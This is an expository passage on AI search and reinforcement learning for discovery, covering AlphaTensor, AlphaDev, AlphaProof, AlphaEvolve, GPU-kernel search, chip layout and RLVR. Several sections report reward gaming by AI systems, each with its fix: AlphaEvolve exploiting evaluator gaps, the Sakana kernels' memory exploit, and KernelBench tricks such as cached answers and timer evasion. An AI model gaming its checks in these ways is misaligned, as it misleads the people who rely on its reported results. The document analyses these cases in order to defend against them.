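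These games have only one player, so self-play cannot supply an evenly matched opponent. A program looking for a proof may fail every time at first and so have no successes to learn from. Each project therefore needed a substitute for that opponent.

### AlphaTensor: fewer multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Neural networks and scientific programs spend much of their time multiplying matrices. If A has the rows (a₁, a₂) and (a₃, a₄), and B has the rows (b₁, b₂) and (b₃, b₄), the four entries of their product are

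c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The entries are then c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. In c₂, for example, the a₁b₄ terms cancel, leaving a₁b₂ + a₂b₄.

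Saving one multiplication matters because each "number" can itself be a block of a larger matrix. Applied twice, the method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For large N × N matrices, the count grows roughly as N^2.81 instead of N³.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a game. The starting position is a tensor, which for 2 × 2 matrices is a 4 × 4 × 4 block of numbers that records which products belong in which entry of the answer. Its entry (i, j, k) is 1 if aᵢbⱼ is part of c_k and 0 otherwise, so it contains eight ones.

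On each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The list u gives a combination of A's entries, v gives a combination of B's entries, and w shows which entries of the answer use their product. The program subtracts uᵢvⱼw_k from each entry (i, j, k) of the tensor. The player wins by reducing the tensor to zero, which proves that the moves add up to the original tensor and so form a correct multiplication method with one multiplication per move.

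Strassen's m₃ corresponds to the move u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1), w = (0, 1, 0, 1). It clears the entry for a₁b₂ in c₂ but creates three new non-zero entries, so the total rises from eight to ten. The obvious approach clears one entry per move and takes eight moves. Strassen's takes seven but passes through positions that look worse, so looking ahead helps a player find it.

AlphaTensor loses one point for each move. If it reaches the move limit before solving the problem, it also loses points equal to an estimate of the number of moves still needed. Failed attempts therefore get different scores, so AlphaTensor can learn from them before it has solved anything.

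For most of the interesting sizes, there are more than 10^12 possible moves at each step, so the network proposes a sample of moves for the search to consider. Because breaking a tensor into few pieces is much harder than building one, Fawzi and colleagues built five million practice tensors from random pieces, which gave each a known solution. They trained the network on these as well as on its own games. This worked much better than either kind of training alone, even though the random tensors did not resemble the real targets. The team also rewrote each target in about 100,000 equivalent forms, and solving any of them would give a solution to the original. Training took about a week.

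AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices and improved on the best known methods for several larger matrix sizes. It multiplied a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, where the previous best was 80. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, it needed 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in 50 years. For ordinary numbers it only matched Strassen's 49, but it found more than 14,000 different ways to do so. Combining its methods improved the record for more than 70 sizes with dimensions up to 12.

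Multiplications can be counted exactly, but the count is only a proxy for speed, since additions and moving data also take time. In another experiment, Fawzi and colleagues subtracted the measured running time from the reward. AlphaTensor then found methods for 8,192 × 8,192 matrices that ran faster than Strassen's, even though they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. Methods tuned for one type of chip did less well on another. The proxy was easy to correct because the team could time every finished program.

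Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI used AI to prove in November 2026 that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. The exponent describes how the number of multiplications grows as matrices become very large, so the proof does not show which method is fastest at the sizes people use.

### AlphaDev: sorting one instruction at a time

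Programs that sort long lists repeatedly call small routines that sort a few items, so programmers had already heavily optimized these routines. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) had AlphaDev build such routines from scratch in assembly, the low-level language of instructions such as "copy this value" or "compare these two".

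In this game, the state is the program written so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running it on test inputs. A move adds one instruction to the end. The reward combines the correctness of the outputs with either the program's length or its measured running time. One wrong instruction can ruin the whole program, which makes the game hard to explore.

One of AlphaDev's discoveries saves an instruction in a standard routine for sorting three numbers. Near the end, the routine computes the smallest of A, B and C. But an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so the routine only needs to compute the smaller of A and B.

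| Routine | Instructions, human version | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time saved by AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 | – |
| Sort exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 | – |
| Sort up to 3 items | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 items | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 items | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |

The times in the last column come from separate training runs that rewarded speed instead of length. For up to five items, AlphaDev's shortest program had 45% fewer instructions than the human version, but its fastest program took only about 6% less time. Length predicts speed well in the fixed-size routines, where the processor carries out every instruction in order, but poorly in programs that can branch and skip some instructions.

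Developers added AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five items to a standard C++ library, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The new versions improved speed by up to 70% for lists of five items but by only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000, presumably because a long sort spends most of its time outside these routines. Most users would therefore notice a gain much smaller than 70%.

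For the sorting routines, passing the tests proves correctness. The programs only compare and move values, so their behaviour depends only on the relative order of the inputs. Three numbers can come in only 13 orders, counting ties, and a program that handles all 13 will sort any three numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues published exhaustive tests with the routines.

Mankowitz and colleagues also trained AlphaDev to write a routine that decodes numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing data. The result was about three times as fast as the human version on single values. The checker used only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common cases, so a program could pass every test and still fail on another input. They report no such false positives.

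Showing that a program is the shortest possible is harder still. The team proved by brute force that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three items. The search covered roughly 10^32 programs and took more than three days, even after skipping many hopeless ones. The same approach is infeasible for four or more items.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the fixed-size routines. The team compared AlphaDev with a random search that repeatedly changes a program and usually keeps improvements. When this search started from a good human program, it matched the length of AlphaDev's programs for three, four and five items and used less computation, but it failed to find the best programs when it started from nothing. For the branching routines, it produced slower programs than AlphaDev even with a good starting point. The search examined up to 31 trillion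 programs, while AlphaDev examined at most 12 million. The advantage of AlphaZero's method was clearest where nobody could supply a nearly finished answer and program length was a poor guide to speed.

### AlphaProof: Lean as the referee

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof works.

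The state consists of the available facts and remaining goals, which Lean displays during a proof. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes this state. Suppose the task is to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One tactic assumes "P and Q", and another splits the goal into two goals, Q and P. Both follow directly from the assumption, and Lean then reports that no goals remain.

AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest branch counts towards the score. If one part needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the remaining score is −5, not −8. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. At a split, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them.

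A tactic can be almost any text, so AlphaProof has no fixed list of moves like the one for Go. Its network proposes several tactics, Lean discards those that don't work, and the search samples more at promising states. The program also merges tactics that lead to the same state. This partly avoids the problem Jang described with tree search in language models, which rarely produce the same line of thought twice.

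The AlphaProof team blocked the known ways for the prover to get credit without a valid proof. The environment rejects tactics that use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Standard Lean then checks every finished proof in a separate run, which also confirms that the proof relies on only three widely accepted axioms.

#### Eighty million practice problems

AlphaZero began with random play. Before reinforcement learning started, AlphaProof's three-billion-parameter network trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library.

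Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a system learning to prove theorems needs many different statements to practise on, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about one million problems into around 80 million Lean statements, including many different translations of the same problem.

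AlphaProof had no information about which statements were true, so the system randomly assigned it to prove or disprove each one. A scheduling program prioritised statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others over those it always proved or never solved. This kept the difficulty close to AlphaProof's ability, much as an evenly matched opponent does in self-play. The network trained only on successful proofs and disproofs, whereas AlphaZero also learned from the losing side's moves.

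The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days, and translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days. Go required almost no such preparation because the program could generate practice games from the rules.

#### Training on a single problem

AlphaProof can keep training after it receives a difficult problem, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains on these along with the original. It can learn from solving the easier variants even when it cannot yet solve the original.

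The team tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and on 189 from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. The IMO set left out geometry.

| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
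| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The setup in the last row solved about 15 percentage points more of the problems than the one in the second row. It solved problems that search alone could not, but used 1,000 times as much computation. With test-time training, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of the combinatorics problems.

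At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some asked contestants to find an answer and then prove it, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved about 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth. It then proved the right answers to all three, using two to three days of test-time training for each, while human contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

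Only five contestants solved the sixth problem. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x² − 3x + 2 is positive whenever x < 1 or x > 2. If the translator writes "and" in place of "or", the statement covers only numbers that are both less than 1 and greater than 2, and no such numbers exist. Lean will then accept a short proof that makes no use of the quadratic, and it would also accept a proof that the quadratic is negative under the same condition.

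Mistakes of this kind are common. Before the 2024 Olympiad, about three Lean experts checked the translation model's attempts at 50 representative IMO problems and found that it had translated 60% of them correctly. The rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. People make such mistakes too. Hubert and colleagues found and corrected false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a widely used set of test problems in Lean, before using it. At the Olympiad itself, the experts had still not translated one of the combinatorics problems after a day.

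A bad translation does little harm in training, because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and the practice may be useful whatever the statement means. The error is serious when someone wants an answer to the original question.

This differs from reward gaming as long as the prover doesn't control the statement, as in AlphaProof's case. A system rewarded for proving statements it wrote itself could score well by writing easy ones. To improve its translator, the team used statements that experts had translated. A small version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each machine translation was equivalent to the expert's, and the translator then trained on the translations it proved equivalent. This method needs a correct translation for comparison, so it can't check the translation of a new problem.

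### Checked proofs in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had gone from contest problems to some of the best-known questions in mathematics. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can start smoothly and then break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the version the system solved, a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows, acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and producing the Lean version took another 17.

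In November, Anthropic and OpenAI independently proved VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about how hard it is to compute the permanent of a matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for computing large determinants, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Both proofs have Lean versions, and Root.cz reports that Anthropic's also passed three independently written checkers.

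Extra checkers protect against bugs in Lean, but not against a theorem statement badly translated into Lean. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The risk of a bad translation depends on the theorem. Anthropic's Claude also produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, so a reader can check the statement without following millions of lines of proof. A statement about fluid flow needs many more definitions, and each could be slightly wrong.

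*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found a related mismatch between OpenAI's written paper on its Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean code. The code often assumes that certain functions are smoother than the paper does. In one estimate, the paper calls for four additional derivatives and the Lean version uses five, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains. Lean has therefore checked a weaker version of that step than the one in the paper.

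The theorem itself still stands. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps can't rely on the Lean check. *Unit* (2026) proposes a proof checker that makes it easier to compare the steps of a formal proof with those of a detailed written one, though someone still has to make the comparison.

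OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough for outsiders to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed to these results. OpenAI reports that it had been training a new internal model since August 28, but does not name the method. Anthropic attributes its VP ≠ VNP proof to an internal research version of Claude. Hubert and colleagues cite earlier models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that reinforcement learning improves a language model's reasoning, so it probably played some part in training the newer models.

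The search OpenAI describes also differs from AlphaProof's method. The agents found their proof first, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then translated it into Lean. OpenAI does not describe Lean as a source of rewards during the search. Its staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success on the related Euler equations, and used its coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The 2026 proofs involve far harder mathematics than AlphaProof's 2024 work, but AlphaProof is better evidence about AlphaZero's method because DeepMind published how it trained the system.

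## Searching for programs and designs against an automatic score

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof each trained a neural network on their own attempts. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, skip this training. They prompt an existing language model to write programs, score the programs automatically, and base the next round on the best ones. This is evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning, because it trains no policy. But it also selects for high scores, so it finds the same kinds of flaw in the scoring.

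### How the search works

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. Checking a collection is easy, but finding a large cap set is hard because there are so many possibilities, around 3^1600 for n = 8.

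A fixed program builds the cap set one list at a time, always adding the list with the highest priority that breaks no rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. Each round has four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two stored programs, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and counts the lists in the resulting set. It discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid output.
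4. FunSearch stores the program with its score.

FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations, called islands. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island, which stops the whole search from settling on a single idea. With about a million samples from the language model, it found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, the largest known at the time. The winning program was simple enough for the researchers to derive an explicit description of the set from it.

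AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) follows the same loop with stronger language models. It edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch rewrote one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions. Users can also have AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for the desired object. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model leads to millions of quick trials.

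AlphaTensor, which did use reinforcement learning, had only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaZero's training method was therefore not essential even for a problem DeepMind had already turned into a game. The comparison is imperfect, though, because AlphaEvolve could draw on what its language models had learned from text and code.

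*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) suggests that AlphaEvolve can still be viewed in terms of reinforcement learning, with the program as the state, an edit as an action and the score as the reward. This view is useful for thinking about the incentives, but the language model that proposes the edits does not learn from the reward. It only receives earlier programs in its prompt.

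### Results on 67 problems

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. The table gives some examples.

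| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Side of the smallest cube known to hold 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Volume of a "sofa" that fits around two corners in three dimensions | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy at most 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

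In the last problem, the running total of any evenly spaced terms (every second term, every third, and so on) must stay between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve found a sequence of 200 terms without help and one of 380 after the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try, but the longest possible sequence is known to have 1,160. Expert advice almost always improved the results.

These are modest improvements, and Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that a specialist could have obtained any one of them in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, though most of its members were not specialists in those fields. The team also looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures and found none. That is weak evidence for the conjectures, since AlphaEvolve is best at combining standard ideas and a counterexample might need a new idea.

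A program could score solutions to every problem, and for most problems the score rose gradually as a solution improved. To find seven infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, for example, the researchers scored the distances between the cylinders rather than counting touching pairs, so the score improved as the arrangement got closer to a solution. AlphaEvolve found a near-exact arrangement in two hours.

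### Gaps between the points an evaluator checks

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Their clearest example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines called edges. The edge density ρ is the fraction of pairs joined by an edge, and the triangle density is the fraction of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find the lowest triangle density that a very large graph can have at each ρ. Mathematicians already knew the answer, so the experiment tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it.

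AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's two densities as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. A smaller area meant a better score. But between certain points, the true curve bulges above the straight line.

At ρ = 1/2, a graph can have no triangles. At ρ = 2/3, the lowest possible triangle density is 2/9, or about 0.222. At the midpoint, ρ = 7/12, the straight line between these two points has a height of 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. The evaluator was therefore giving credit for graphs that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made its area smaller than the area under the true curve.

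The researchers repaired the evaluator with two facts about graphs. Removing edges never creates triangles, so the minimum never falls as the density ρ increases. The minimum also rises at most three times as fast as ρ. The new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of them. With only the two points above, the height at ρ = 7/12 becomes 0.222. This is too high, but a program can lower it only by supplying a real graph with a density near 7/12. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

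The team had made the task harder by asking only for 100 lists of numbers, without telling AlphaEvolve what they represented. Programs whose points happened to cut off more of the curve scored better, and the search kept them, so the exploit doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Any evaluator that samples something continuous has the same weakness. In the first problem the team tried, the evaluator estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve proposed highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, a restriction that had worked well on similar problems.

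The team anticipated this trouble in the sofa problem. A sofa that fits inside the corridor at every moment the evaluator checks could still pass through a wall between two of those moments. Tao (2025) explains in *math discovery at scale* that the evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. The resulting score of 1.81 in the table is rigorous, but lower than the sofa's real volume, which the team estimates at 1.84.

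Rounding can also create loopholes. The team asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator counted distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot, where the differences between distances were too small to detect. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the rounding error could be. Exact checks are slower, so the team sometimes had to choose between a fast evaluator that could be exploited and a slower, more reliable one.

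In most of these cases the researchers noticed the exploit because they knew roughly which scores were possible. For example, an area below the known minimum had to be wrong. A surprising score can also expose a human mistake, as it did in a problem about the roots of polynomials. The team expected AlphaEvolve to confirm the exact boundary of a region, but it could not push the boundary as far as they had predicted. They then realised that they had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician has since proved the two corrected inequalities they proposed.

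### Information and test cases

An exactly computed score can still reward the wrong thing. Bérczi's study of singularities, the points where a geometric shape has a corner or crosses itself, is an example. Mathematicians remove singularities by repeating an operation called a blow-up, which replaces the bad point with something larger and usually better behaved. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which measures how bad the singularity is and keeps falling until the singularity is gone. Nobody has found such a function for one large class of shapes in four or more dimensions.

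Bérczi had AlphaEvolve write candidate functions and tested them on simulated sequences of blow-ups. The score penalised a function whenever it failed to fall as required. In the first few runs, some functions exploited information about how long the process had been running, such as the number of exceptional divisors, which are the new pieces that blow-ups add to the shape. If that number rises by one at every step, its negative falls by one, so a function could avoid the penalty by counting blow-ups without measuring the singularity.

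Bérczi then restricted the functions' inputs to a fixed list of measurements of the current singularity, with no access to the history of the run. A further test required identical inputs to produce identical outputs. The restriction on inputs probably mattered more, because the test alone would not catch a step counter supplied as an input, which gives consistent results.

AlphaEvolve later found a function with no violations on 71 test singularities. Bérczi conjectured a general rule from it and then found a counterexample. Adding counterexamples and other difficult cases brought the test set to 100, and a new function passed all of them. This function could be a starting point for a proof, but passing 100 cases doesn't show that it works on other singularities.

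A program can fit the cases it is scored on without working reliably on others, as Georgiev and colleagues found with AlphaEvolve. They tested it on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. An easy arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles. For n = 36 that is 70 tiles, while the best arrangement uses 45. The researchers asked for a method that worked for every n but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimal arrangement for all perfect squares, but its results for other values of n were inconsistent.

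*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) guards against one form of this problem by randomly relabelling each test case several times and scoring the program on its worst or nearly worst result. Programs that depend on how the points of a graph are numbered then score badly. Bérczi also preferred about ten short runs to one long one, so that a loophole found in one run could be closed in the next.

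Evaluators that include a language model are harder to repair. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given it, with instructions never to reveal it. The best programs became good at phrasing questions so that the model gave the formula away, for instance by restating it while discussing whether the function was periodic. The researchers stopped the leak by limiting the model to "yes" and "no", but many of its answers were then wrong.

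### GPU programs

Mathematical evaluators can use exact arithmetic. But searching for faster kernels, which are programs for graphics processors, requires checking each kernel's output and measuring its running time, both on a machine that the kernel can affect.

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside programmers soon tested the published kernels and found that one with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, apologised, and said it would revise its paper.

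One such exploit can occur when the evaluator runs a trusted program first and leaves the right answer in the processor's memory. When the new kernel then requests a block of memory for its output, it may receive the same block. A kernel that does almost nothing and returns the block unchanged will then match the trusted answer and finish very quickly. Filling the memory with meaningless numbers before each test prevents this.

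Sakana took its tasks from KernelBench, a set of 250 problems from Stanford University. KernelBench reports the fraction of tasks on which a kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch, for a chosen p. It judges correctness by comparing outputs on a few random inputs. Its developers and users have documented several other ways to score well without writing a faster kernel:

- storing the answer from one run and returning it when the same input comes back;
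- starting the work in a separate queue on the processor, so that the timer stops before the work is finished;
- calling the PyTorch operation that the kernel is supposed to replace;
- skipping a calculation whose result is almost constant on the test inputs.

The last of these comes partly from the benchmark, since some tasks had outputs that hardly depended on the input. Testing on new inputs of different sizes would expose both this problem and the stored answers. Waiting for every queue to finish before stopping the clock would fix the timing exploit. A physical limit can also serve as a warning, much as the known curve did for the graphs. A processor can move only so much data per second, so a kernel that appears to exceed that rate must have skipped some of the work.

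### Chip layout

A chip designer cannot measure the real outcome so quickly. Finding out how fast a finished layout will run and how much power it will use takes hours or days of specialised software. In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a method in *Nature* that used a quicker estimate as the reward. Unlike AlphaEvolve, this was reinforcement learning. A policy placed the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory units, one at a time on a grid. Conventional software then placed the many small components, and the policy received a single reward at the end:

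reward = −(wire length + λ · congestion + γ · density)

Wire length is an estimate of the total wiring. Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. λ and γ are the weights on congestion and density. Wire length, congestion and density are all proxies for the finished chip's speed, power use and area. The team reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as human experts' or better, and Google used it in designing its TPU chips.

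Other researchers doubted that reinforcement learning was responsible for the results. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time, did better in most of the group's comparisons. The group also found that the proxy correlated only weakly with the quality of the finished layout. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, argued that the original paper left out too much for anyone to reproduce it and lacked fair comparisons.

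Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not run the method as published. They said the group had not first trained the policy on other chip designs, had used much less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested older types of chip. Google added that it had used the method's layouts in several generations of TPUs. *Nature* investigated the criticisms, published an addendum in 2024 and did not retract the paper.

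The method can produce layouts good enough to manufacture, but it isn't settled whether it beats well-tuned annealing or commercial software given the same computing time. Outsiders can't test this on Google's own designs because those are secret. A working TPU shows that its layout passed the final checks, but an annealer's layout might have passed them too. The weak correlation between proxy cost and the quality of the finished chip also limits what the critics can conclude. Beating Google's method on proxy cost is little evidence of a better chip, and only comparisons of finished layouts can settle which method is better.

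### Where an exploit is stored

When AlphaEvolve finds a loophole in the evaluator, the exploit is stored only in a database of programs. Georgiev and colleagues could therefore correct the evaluator and start again with the same language model, which the earlier run had not changed. Preparing a problem took them at most a few hours, so they lost little time.

They also wanted only one object for each problem, and they could take their time inspecting it. Whether a packing of cubes is valid doesn't depend on how the program found it, so the final check can be far slower and stricter than the one that guides the search. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires such a check for mathematical discoveries, either through a proof that a computer can confirm or through certification by an expert. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a circuit that AlphaEvolve had simplified also had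 to pass separate verification. A scheduling rule it wrote for Google's data centres had been in use for over a year, and Google could measure the gain in operation, an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources recovered.

Inspecting a program can lead to discoveries as well as expose errors. In another project that Quanta Magazine describes, five mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for arrangements of permutations that made a certain quantity large. When they read the program it produced, they noticed that it became very short for some sizes, which led them to discover a high-dimensional cube that nobody had seen there in 50 years of work on the subject.

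These safeguards work only if someone applies them before relying on the result. Sakana's kernels were also single objects that anyone could test, but outsiders did the testing, and only after the company had announced the speed-ups.

Reinforcement learning stores what it finds in the policy's parameters. If a score rewards an exploit during training, the policy becomes more likely to use it on later tasks, including those whose results nobody will inspect. Correcting the score afterwards does not remove the behavior. Removing it requires further training or a return to an earlier version of the policy. Google's layout policy also carried what it had learned from one chip to the next, but engineers put every layout through the full design checks before manufacture. When a language model is trained on millions of automatically scored answers, nobody checks each answer individually.

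## Training language models on answers that can be checked

Developers now train language models on large collections of mathematics and programming problems, and a program scores every attempt. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The language model is the policy, and each token it writes is an action. The reward is usually 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't.

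### One round of training

Suppose the problem is to add up the first 50 odd numbers, and the stored answer is 2,500. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Each solution contains some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and ends with an answer in a marked place. The checker compares only the final answer with the stored one. If two solutions end in 2,500, they get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. Training then makes those two solutions more likely and the other six less likely. For a programming problem, the checker runs the code on test cases instead.

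How much each solution counts depends on the algorithm. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two of eight attempts accepted, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Other results for a group of eight work out as follows:

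| Attempts accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success counts for more in training than a common one. When all eight attempts at a problem succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from it.

Subtracting the mean reduces noise, as subtracting an average player's result does in games. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the average with a second network, usually about as large as the model. GRPO estimates it from the other attempts, so it doesn't need the second network.

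Training then changes the model's parameters to increase

average over i of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D

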